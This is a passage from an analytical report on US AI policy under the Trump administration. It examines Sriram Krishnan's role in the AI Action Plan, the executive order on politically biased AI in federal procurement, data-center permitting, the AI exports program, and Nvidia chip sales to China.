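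Krishnan's emphasis on allies is also selective. The international pillar has one recommended action on selling American AI abroad and seven under its three objectives on controlling exports and protecting technology. The plan calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power, extending controls to more chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies to adopt similar rules. This count may understate the importance of sales, since Trump signed an order on that action the day the plan was released. Still, a reader who knew the plan only from Krishnan's summary would expect it to focus on sales and be surprised by how many restrictions it recommends.

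Krishnan's summary also leaves out workers, although the plan lists them first among its principles. Sacks did mention them in the White House press release, saying that the country must "center American workers" and avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Krishnan was speaking to investors and executives and had less reason to dwell on training programs, so the omission may reflect his audiences more than his priorities.

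Krishnan has also said that the plan takes the risks of AI seriously. That is truer than his slogan suggests. By a generous count, ten of the plan's 30 objectives are mainly about safety or security, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, deepfakes in court and planning for AI failures. The plan acknowledges that how the most advanced systems work is "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military research, lead a program on understanding and controlling AI systems and protecting them against attack. It also calls for CAISI to test advanced models for national security risks.

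The firmest of these measures is a recommended requirement that every institution receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would apply to laboratories and, indirectly, to their suppliers. The plan contains no comparable requirement for the companies that build the most capable AI models. CAISI is to test those models "in partnship with" their developers, but the plan does not say what should happen if a developer refuses or a model does badly.

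Krishnan's claim about taking risks seriously holds if that means studying and preparing for them, but not if it means requiring AI companies to reduce them. Broadband Breakfast described him as "brushing aside" fears of unchecked AI development at the Politico summit, so he probably did not see the lack of such requirements as a fault.

### Was Biden's policy only about existential risk?

On Law Disrupted, Krishnan claimed that the Biden administration cared only about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That is hard to reconcile with the breadth of Executive Order 14110. The Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* also counts against the claim, because it describes a large body of Biden-era guidance and enforcement on workers' rights and AI. The institute is sympathetic to labor and wants that work continued,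 but readers can accept that the policies existed without sharing its opinion of them.

The plan itself is better evidence, because the administration had no wish to flatter Biden. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its 2023 guide to managing AI risks. It also calls for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, opened under Biden, and praises the budget office for loosening his rules on the government's own use of AI. Hardly any of this has to do with human extinction.

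The administration kept much of the work that comes closest to Krishnan's description. Biden's order also addressed AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons and, like the plan, used federal research money to encourage DNA screening. The main thing the administration dropped was Biden's reporting rule for the largest models. Krishnan may have had that rule in mind, since it grew out of worries about catastrophe, but his claim is wrong as a description of the whole policy.

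Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, described the difference between the administrations in a way that fits the two documents better than Krishnan's account does. On a podcast of the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), she agreed with another lawyer that there was some continuity in how both administrations treated mission-critical uses of AI, but she thought the philosophical divide was "really real". She argued that the Trump administration was much more skeptical of government intervention and that the divide extended to subjects such as energy and the use of federal land.

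### How people received the plan

Business leaders welcomed the plan in statements collected by the American Presidency Project, an online archive. The chip designer Arm expected it to speed up data center construction and increase exports, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, supported the parts on infrastructure, permits and training. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its focus on the benefits of AI. Although sincere enough, these endorsements come from companies that stood to gain from the plan.

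Reporters noticed the same thing but were less impressed. On the morning of the launch, the Associated Press report *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) described the plan as a combination of industry requests and attacks on "woke AI". On its podcast, Just Security asked whether the country was building the right guardrails as it expanded AI, and what message the plan sent to allies and adversaries.

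The U.S. Senate held a hearing on the plan seven weeks later, on September 10. The hearing record, *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), includes Kratsios's replies to written questions from two Republican and three Democratic senators.

The most serious complaint about the plan is that it gives AI companies a great deal and requires very little of them. They would get faster permits, lighter regulation, help with exports and a government eager to buy their products. In exchange, the White House would count on them to cooperate with safety tests. If a company's interests conflicted with the public's, for example because a profitable model was also dangerous, nothing in the plan would make the company put the public first.

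The AI Action Plan argued that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it quoted a speech in Paris where Vance warned that heavy regulation would unfairly help established companies. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that startups often can't. Under the plan, AI would remain subject to existing laws, and it suggested that regulators explore using tests of AI systems when they apply those laws. A medical AI product, for example, would still have to satisfy the rules for medical products.

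Vance's argument is strong against broad rules that would apply to every developer, but much weaker against rules limited to the largest models, because few startups can afford to train one. Biden had limited his reporting requirement to such models. Existing laws are no substitute for such rules, because they mostly apply to particular products and uses, and the danger may come from what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has turned it into a product.

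By the time Krishnan spoke to Law Disrupted, the administration had departed from this approach. It had slowed the release of some models, although the plan left the decision "whether and how to release an open or closed model" to the developer. The show's producers present the slowdown as consistent with deregulation.

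## The orders on data-center permits and political bias in AI

Two of the three executive orders that Trump signed at the launch of the AI Action Plan concerned domestic policy. One set conditions on the AI models that federal agencies buy, and the other tried to shorten permitting and environmental reviews for large data centers. There is better evidence for Krishnan's part in the order on federal purchases than for his part in any passage of the plan. His known connection to the data-center order is that he promoted it.

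### Krishnan and the order on "woke AI"

Six days before the launch, Ramkumar and Linskey (2025) reported for Dow Jones in *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* that officials were preparing an order against AI models they saw as too liberal. Google's Gemini had drawn criticism in 2024 for producing images of a Black George Washington and racially diverse Nazis. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the trend had troubled Sacks and Krishnan, whom the reporters called "the architects of the executive order".

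On the day of the signing, Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) also credited the two men with designing the order. *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, described countering "woke" chatbots as a focus of theirs.

The Dow Jones story deserves some weight because its sources were well informed, as they also knew that an order on AI exports was coming, and they named Krishnan before anyone had a reason to assign credit. But they were anonymous, and Axios gave no source, so it may have followed the earlier story. Both articles name Krishnan alongside Sacks, and neither specifies what each man contributed.

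Neither article says that Krishnan wrote the text. Ball told Statecraft that OSTP ran the agency reviews for all the orders associated with the plan, and that the orders were short because they were "written by a writer". He didn't name the writer, but he publishes a newsletter and may have meant himself. The Revolving Door Project names three policies that Krishnan helped draft. This order is not among them, although the group does not present its list as complete. It is reasonable to credit Krishnan, with Sacks, for the idea and design of the order, but calling him its author would require a draft or a witness willing to be named.

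### Two principles for the models that agencies buy

In the order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump told agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Large language models, which power chatbots, generate text in response to a user's prompt.

The first principle is "truth-seeking". A model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality". Models should be nonpartisan tools that don't slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them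 or can readily see them.

Those last conditions make the order milder than its title suggests. A model might unintentionally lean to one side because of the text it learned from, and the ban on encoding judgments would not apply. Trump also told the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Read literally, this would let a company sell the government a politically slanted model as long as it was open about the slant. The order has no similar exception to its truth-seeking requirement.

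The order is less even-handed about which ideology it targets. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", and all three of the order's examples of biased output lean to the left. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third gave an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

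Agencies have to write the two principles into new contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The charge could be large if the agency has built the model into many of its systems.

### How a vendor shows that it complies

The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance and took about three weeks longer. On December 11, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies a memorandum. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

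- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the results of tests
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox will do

Developers tend to produce most of this paperwork anyway. None of the four items has to include a test of the model for political bias.

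An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it, as it might for a chatbot that talks to the public. It can request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, and the results of any bias tests the vendor has run. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech praising a Republican senator and then for the same speech about a Democrat, and check whether the model complies as readily and writes as warmly in both cases. Agencies can also ask whether a developer has altered the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which, taken literally, includes American states as well as foreign countries.

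The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* makes the memorandum sound stricter than it is. Vought told agencies that they must ask vendors for some things and may ask for others, including bias measurements.

The guidance covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable, and it does not require agencies to apply the rules to free open-source models. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses for its own office work. Vought left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle. This makes the standard look more neutral, but the words remain in Trump's order, which Vought could not change.

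How much each of the two principles matters depends on the task. Lawfare lists current uses of language models in government, such as summarizing reports, delivering benefits and, reportedly, helping the Food and Drug Administration review plans for clinical trials. Few of these give a model much opportunity to express political views. Vought similarly expected truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

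### From guidance to contracts

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, is dated May 8, about two months later. In it, the department turned a fairly permissive memorandum into a longer set of requirements.

The letter applies when AI is a predominant part of what the Department of Energy is buying. Contracting officers should require a plan for testing and reducing bias, and minimum standards of accuracy. They must also include a clause on the two principles, which contractors must pass down to subcontractors at every level. Before the department puts a system into use, it must check it for bias, accuracy and security flaws. The department thus made the testing that Vought had left optional a normal part of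 buying AI.

The department's idea of bias is also broader than Trump's. The letter defines it as systematic prejudice or unfairness in a system's outcomes and refers to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. Staff must assess each system's implications for civil rights and privacy before they ask for bids. A company preparing a bid could reasonably conclude that the department wants it to check whether a model treats racial groups unequally, a concern that supporters of DEI would recognize.

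The letter does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. Those laboratories do much of the department's scientific work with AI, so the exception is large. The department said the policy was complicated to apply to research and promised further guidance.

No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract or charged a vendor under the order. The rules may still have led vendors to change their models or settle complaints quietly. In his memorandum, Vought told agencies to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation, so most disputes should be resolved before then. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget director extends it. If it expires, Trump's order would remain in effect, but agencies would no longer have common instructions for applying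 it.

### Can anybody measure neutrality?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected on the day of the signing. It told Axios that neutrality was "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends.

Paired prompts work when the two cases ought to get the same treatment, as with two senators and two speeches. They are much less useful when the facts favor one side, because an accurate model will then give lopsided answers and a tester has to decide whether the imbalance is bias or truth. The order's two principles can also conflict in such cases. If a user asks whether employers discriminate by race, a model that cites studies finding that they do is answering a factual question, but it may also be using the concept of "systemic racism", which the order lists as an element of DEI.

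Krishnan heard a version of this objection on Law Disrupted. Quinn, the host, brought up a New York City law that requires companies using AI in hiring to audit it for bias every year. He said data scientists would call that "easier said than done" and asked what it meant to show that a system was not biased. Quinn was criticizing a local rule of the kind the administration opposed, and Krishnan did not dispute the point. But the objection applies at least as well to political bias, where people disagree more about the right answer.

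The administration's best reply is in the details of the order. Trump told the budget office to allow for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and accept disclosure as a way to comply. Vought followed those instructions fairly closely, and no vendor has to reach a particular neutrality score. This answers much of the worry that the standard is impossible to meet, but it also means that an honest company can comply mainly by handing over documents, so the order may do little to make models more accurate.

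The Center for Democracy and Technology also objected on speech grounds, noting that the Supreme Court does not allow the government to use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract. The administration answers that it is only choosing what to buy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet released that day, presents the order as protection against answers that put ideology ahead of accuracy. In the order, Trump said the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

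A buyer is entitled to ask for an accurate product, and a school district that rejects an inaccurate textbook is not censoring its publisher. An AI company, however, usually trains one model and sells it to everybody. It could give the government a version with different instructions, but training a separate model is expensive. If a company fears losing federal contracts, the easiest precaution is to change the model that the public also uses.

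Trump seemed to welcome this. At the signing he encouraged all American companies to join the government in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Krishnan spoke of removing bias from "all of our models" when he described the federal AI law the administration wanted. Neither remark has legal force, but both suggest the goal went beyond improving government purchasing.

Ramkumar and Linskey reported that people in the industry might suspect favoritism, because Elon Musk's company xAI advertised its models as "anti-woke" and Musk was a close friend of Sacks. Shortly before the order came out, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts praising Hitler. The same month, the Defense Department gave xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September 2025, *Anti-'woke' policy rollout brings uncertainty for US federal AI deployment* (Whitford, 2025)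 reported that a new deal to offer Grok across federal agencies had added to the uncertainty for contractors, who might also face lawsuits.

Grok is a good test of whether agencies apply the order fairly. Its posts praising Hitler are hard to reconcile with either principle, although they are nothing like the order's examples. If agencies objected only to the kinds of answers on Trump's list, the critics would be right that neutrality was a cover for one side's preferences. There has been no known enforcement against anyone, so the evidence so far doesn't show whether agencies apply the order fairly.

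### Which data centers get faster permits

Trump's other domestic order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average. It also covers what these centers depend on, including power lines, gas pipelines, power plants, chips and networking equipment.

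A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects. Because the order's definition of a data center already includes the 100-megawatt threshold, any data center that meets the definition qualifies. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers and energy projects. The list of power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable" sources, which can run on demand, but not wind or solar.

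The order deals with several kinds of federal review:

| Law or process | What Trump told agencies to do |
|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | Find or create "categorical exclusions" for work that normally has no significant environmental effect, so that it needs no detailed study |
| Federal grants and loans | Presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger an environmental review |
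| FAST-41, a law for coordinating permits | Consider listing projects on a public dashboard with schedules, and help eligible ones get faster, coordinated review |
| Endangered Species Act | For sites on federal land, hold a single broad consultation on common construction work over the next ten years |
| Laws on wetlands and waterways | Study whether data centers need their own nationwide permit |
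| Air, water and waste laws | Write or change regulations to speed up permits, and identify polluted sites that developers could reuse |

Trump also told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. An exclusion or a general permit can save a developer months or years, because officials do the analysis once for a whole class of projects. But a class may include some projects with larger effects than usual, which a quick review might miss.

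The order could help only where the federal government was already involved. A company that builds on private land with its own money may need few federal approvals, and the National Environmental Policy Act applies only to federal decisions. The order probably matters more for the pipelines and power lines that serve a data center than for the building itself. Many of its instructions were also only first steps. The Army, for instance, had 180 days to study whether a new permit was needed.

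The permitting order's effect is hard to judge because companies were already building large data centers before July 2025. A count of the data centers finished since then would not show how many the order had sped up. To find out, one would have to compare how long similar projects waited for federal approval before and after the order.

### Why Ball played down federal land

Six days before he left office, Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure that Ball described as 30 pages long and "all about federal land". Trump revoked it in the permitting order, which covers federal land much more briefly. He still directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites and allowed the Pentagon to lease land on military bases.

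Ball had political reasons for this, besides doubting that land was the bottleneck. He told Statecraft that building on public land lets opponents argue that the public is making a sacrifice for "distant billionaires in California". He said some Republicans also dislike the idea for sentimental reasons, though he didn't think anyone wanted a data center in the Grand Canyon.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that publishes Statecraft, had argued for using federal land. Tim Fist, a member of its staff, wanted the government to attach conditions to leases, such as cybersecurity guarantees. Ball considered security a real concern but worried that a government landlord could write whatever it liked into a lease. In a note added to the interview, the institute replied that the advantage was in permitting rather than the land itself, because a single authority can handle approvals on a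 federal site that would otherwise be spread among several.

The institute's argument seems stronger than Ball allowed, because the permitting order was meant to fix slow approvals. His worry about leases is also reasonable, since a later president could attach very different conditions. On September 8, 2025, less than seven weeks after the order, the Energy Department asked companies to propose AI data centers on Idaho National Laboratory land. Proposals had to include a security plan, much as Fist had wanted. The request fits Trump's instruction to offer federal sites, although the department might have made it anyway.

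### Krishnan's advocacy and local opposition

Krishnan often advocated faster construction. At Politico's summit in September 2025, he named data centers and energy as the first of the AI Action Plan's three core tenets. The Revolving Door Project reports that at the 2026 Hill and Valley Forum, he said the plan would use permitting reform and executive orders to make it easy for "our builders" to create the energy capacity and data centers the country needed.

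None of this shows that Krishnan helped write the permitting order. The Dow Jones sources who called him an architect of the order on political bias said nothing similar about permits, and Ball attributed the choices on federal land to himself and his colleagues. Krishnan may well have commented on the draft, since his office ran the review, but he can be credited only with promoting the order.

By the summer of 2026, he was also saying, on Law Disrupted, that communities should have rights and protection when companies build data centers near them. The administration wanted the proposed federal law to cover this subject. The permitting order contains no such protection and has no provision on who should pay for the extra electricity. Higher utility bills are a common complaint about data centers, along with water use and air pollution.

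Ball had expected this opposition. In September 2025 he told Statecraft that hostility to AI would appear in politics through "data center NIMBYism" (from "not in my backyard"), mostly in local fights, and called this one of his highest-conviction bets.

The permitting order gives developers little help in such fights. Trump can tell federal agencies to issue permits faster, but he did not override local zoning, so a developer with all its federal permits may still have nowhere to build.

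## Spreading American chips and models abroad

Krishnan thought the race with China would be decided in other countries' markets, and he spent much of his time in government encouraging those countries to buy American AI. The AI Action Plan had the same goal, and the third order Trump signed at the launch set up a program to pursue it. By December 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the first export packages and large chip sales to the Gulf. Chip sales to China had gone much worse, and the best open-weight models were still Chinese.

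### Why sell so widely?

Krishnan made his argument in pieces, across several interviews. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Other countries will adopt somebody's AI, either American or Chinese.
2. Whoever supplies it earns money for research and wins over the developers who build on it.
3. Customers then find it expensive to leave, which gives the supplier's country lasting influence.
4. The United States should therefore sell widely to its allies now, while its products are ahead.

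All four claims are plausible, but none is certain. Few countries can design advanced chips or train leading models, so most will depend on foreign suppliers for some of their AI. But they don't have to get everything from one country. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, a commentary on competition with China, reports that many American businesses have started trying out Chinese models, which they run on US-based platforms. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya could also mix American and Chinese technology, so selling them American chips would not stop them from relying on a Chinese model.

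Export revenue is a more straightforward benefit, provided chipmakers have chips to spare. If American data centers would have bought the same chips, exporting them brings in little extra revenue and leaves American AI companies with less computing power.

Krishnan's case for lasting influence depends on the cost of switching. According to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a summary of a May 2025 interview, he compared the American stack to Windows and Office, products of his former employer, Microsoft, that became harder to give up the longer a customer used them. He expected that a country would likewise find it too costly to switch once it had bought American hardware, tuned its models to run on it and built applications around those models, even if a Chinese model was available through an API, an interface that lets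 other software use it.

The comparison works better for chips than for models. Moving software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can take a lot of engineering, but developers can often switch language models by changing a few lines of code and rerunning their tests.

Influence also depends on how the supplier behaves. Krishnan cited Huawei's success in selling 5G equipment as a precedent to avoid. But the US government spent years warning other governments that relying on Huawei would expose them to pressure from the Chinese government. A government that took the warning seriously might be wary of relying on any foreign supplier, including an American one.

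Selling chips widely also risks a buyer passing them on to China or renting them to Chinese companies. Krishnan accepted that exports needed security conditions, but his argument doesn't settle how strict they should be. Every extra condition makes it easier for Huawei to compete.

### From Paris to New Delhi

Krishnan said on Law Disrupted that ambassadors complained to him at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that they were helping the United States in other matters, but that it would not sell them something "a teenager in America can get access to". He didn't name them, and none is known to have confirmed the conversations.

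The timing makes his story believable. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its AI diffusion rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. A small group of close allies faced few limits. Most countries, including India and some NATO members such as Poland, were in a second tier that capped how much computing power they could import.

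In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Krishnan said that month that the rule had created "GPU haves and GPU have-nots", according to TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train and run most AI models.) The department never enforced the rule but did not formally remove it until November 2026, as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, confirms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So the ambassadors were probably angry mostly about limits that were still to come.

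It is not clear how much Krishnan had to do with ending the rule. Quinn introduced him on Law Disrupted as having worked closely with the Commerce Department on export controls, and Krishnan defended the decision in public. But the department also faced a deadline, since companies would have had to start complying in mid-May.

Trump toured the Gulf that same month, and American companies announced a flurry of projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Krishnan explained the Emirati deal in interviews soon afterwards. TBPN Digest attributes three main terms to him:

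- For every megawatt of data-center capacity that investors build in the UAE, they must build an equal amount in the United States.
- American companies run and maintain most of the chips.
- Checks on the hardware make it hard to move the chips elsewhere, and controls on remote access keep out users from countries of concern.

The summary may not use his exact words, but he told Bloomberg Television much the same about who would run the chips. He thought the press had overlooked the matching investment. He also said that Gulf customers mostly wanted to run AI for uses such as healthcare, education and oil and gas production, and were less interested in training their own large models. He knew the terms well, which suggests he was close to the talks, but he did not say what he had negotiated himself.

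These terms reduce the risk of diversion, because an American cloud company has a lot to lose if it breaks American export law. They also make the offer less attractive to governments that want AI under their own control.

A deal with Qatar, announced on November 23, 2026, follows a similar pattern. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate and up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The deal has rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on who the customers are. The announcement has no megawatt-for-megawatt condition, but it mentions a broader economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

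The administration's export approach, as Krishnan described it, has gone furthest in the Gulf, where governments have plenty of money and energy. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department has authorized large purchases by the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

In September 2025 Krishnan attended the signing of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, in which American firms pledged to invest more than $40 billion in British technology. The Revolving Door Project notes that by December the US had told Britain it was pausing its commitments. The US complained about British food safety regulations, online safety rules and taxes on digital services.

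Little of this was about AI. The pause applied to the government's promises, so the companies could still invest. But it showed other governments that Washington might hold up a technology agreement to win concessions on food. In June 2026 the administration also put export controls on Anthropic's models. Both episodes gave other governments a reason to keep a second supplier, the opposite of what Krishnan wanted.

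At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he mainly criticized the European Union, whose AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. He said Europe should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". Kratsios was friendlier to the hosts. In Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he reminded them that Biden's rule had put India in a "second tier" and said that Trump had repealed it. In practice he had, though the department would not finish the paperwork for another nine months.

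Krishnan's complaint about Europe is partly commercial. He said on Law Disrupted that he could not use Muse Spark, Meta's AI model, while traveling there in the summer of 2026 because Meta had found it too complicated to launch. If he is right about the reason, European regulation was keeping an American company from customers that no export program could win back. Chinese companies have to follow the same rules, however, so they probably gained little from Meta's absence.

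### What the export program offers

The plan's only recommended action on selling AI abroad was for the Commerce Department to gather proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of American AI. Trump ordered the department to do this in the third launch-day order, Executive Order 14320, which gave it 90 days to set up a program. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the department announced the American AI Exports Program on October 21, the day of the deadline.

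A package has to cover every layer of the stack: hardware, data preparation and labeling systems, models, security and applications. Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the groups. Its package, described in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), runs on the company's own cloud system, uses Informatica software to manage data, and offers AI agents based on both Salesforce's models and other developers'.

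The program is meant to compete with Huawei's package deals. CSIS explains that Huawei can offer a government data centers, chips, cloud services, training and maintenance together, often in countries where it has already built the telephone network and knows the ministries. Buying the American equivalent would normally require contracts with several companies. A customer may accept weaker chips if the whole package is cheap and easy to buy.

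Groups of companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. The secretary of commerce makes the final choice but, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025), has to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of OSTP, Krishnan's old office. Krishnan left the White House just as the application period closed, so he had no official part in choosing the winners.

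According to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), American officials may help the chosen groups by promoting their packages to foreign buyers, giving their export license applications priority review and referring them to federal lenders. This help doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or a customer. Financing could come from the Export-Import Bank, which offers loans, guarantees and insurance for American exports, or from the International Development Finance Corporation, which says AI data centers have become the investment that partner governments request most.

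In mid-November 2026 the department approved the first 33 groups. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because Trump has ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the groups, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American commercial diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages.

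Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that summer against using the program to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The first list gives some support to this concern, because Microsoft and IBM have sold technology abroad for decades and Salesforce says that governments in more than 30 countries already use its products. The program would be a success if it won contracts that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, but it is too early to expect any a few weeks after the first approvals.

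On November 30 the department was due to open a second phase, in which companies can seek help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This is sensible, since many customers want only chips or only software. But Krishnan expected the layers of the stack to reinforce one another, and a country that buys only one layer from the United States can more easily switch to another country's suppliers.

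### Krishnan's two positions on chips for China

Krishnan did not always defend selling AI chips to China. The Biden administration restricted the most advanced chips in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory. On May 21 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a "failure". Krishnan replied within hours that there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about what would happen to such chips once inside China. According to TTNews, he agreed with Huang about selling to the rest of the world.

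In July, about a week before launching the AI Action Plan, the administration reversed its curbs on H20 chip sales to China. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), Sacks argued that the sales would keep Huawei from gaining a bigger share of the global market. Semafor quoted Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, as saying that China would develop its own chips if it wasn't buying American ones.

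By September Krishnan was defending the sales as well. Whitford (2025) reports in *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* that his "very simple" reason was that they would increase the American share of the AI market. He added at the Politico summit, according to Broadband Breakfast, that the United States was exporting only older chips and that China wasn't getting them "in enough quantity" to matter. For comparison, he said Elon Musk was about to go from roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a million. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected that even older chips would strengthen Chinese models, but Krishnan told Axios that the exports slowed Huawei's progress by taking revenue away from it.

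The H20 was among the restricted chips in May, when Krishnan was explaining why advanced chips should stay out of China. He may have changed his mind over the summer, but more likely he defended whatever the policy was at the time, as White House advisers usually do. He has not discussed the change publicly in any detail.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. An unnamed person cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) said Trump had concluded that the risk was fairly low because Huawei already offered AI systems that performed comparably. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing disagreed, saying the H200 was six times better than the best chip China could get and that China did not plan to make anything as good for two years.

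Both could be right, because one was talking about systems and the other about single chips. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but that takes more electricity and, above all, more chips.

Whether the sales make sense depends largely on how many chips Huawei can produce. If it could meet Chinese companies' demand, each Nvidia sale would take business from Huawei and add little to China's computing power. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. Chinese companies' growing demand for computing power suggests that Huawei can't make enough chips, at least in the short run. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that Nvidia's H200 chip would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according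 to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Krishnan's reassurances applied poorly to the H200. The chip was older than Blackwell but still Nvidia's second most powerful, and the quantities were no longer small. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is more chips than Musk had when Krishnan made his comparison, though less powerful ones.

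The chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing did not want them. In September 2025 it had told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Within a week of Trump's decision on the H200, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He also signaled that he wasn't sure the approach would work.

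From January 2026 the Commerce Department considered case by case applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and it eventually approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

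Even so, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. The first chips arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were each thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

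The market-share argument depended on Chinese companies buying the better chip if they could. Many wanted to, but their government cared more about becoming independent of American suppliers. Hassett had worried that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell, but China was determined to make them either way. The restrictions have also limited the harm that Pottinger feared. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

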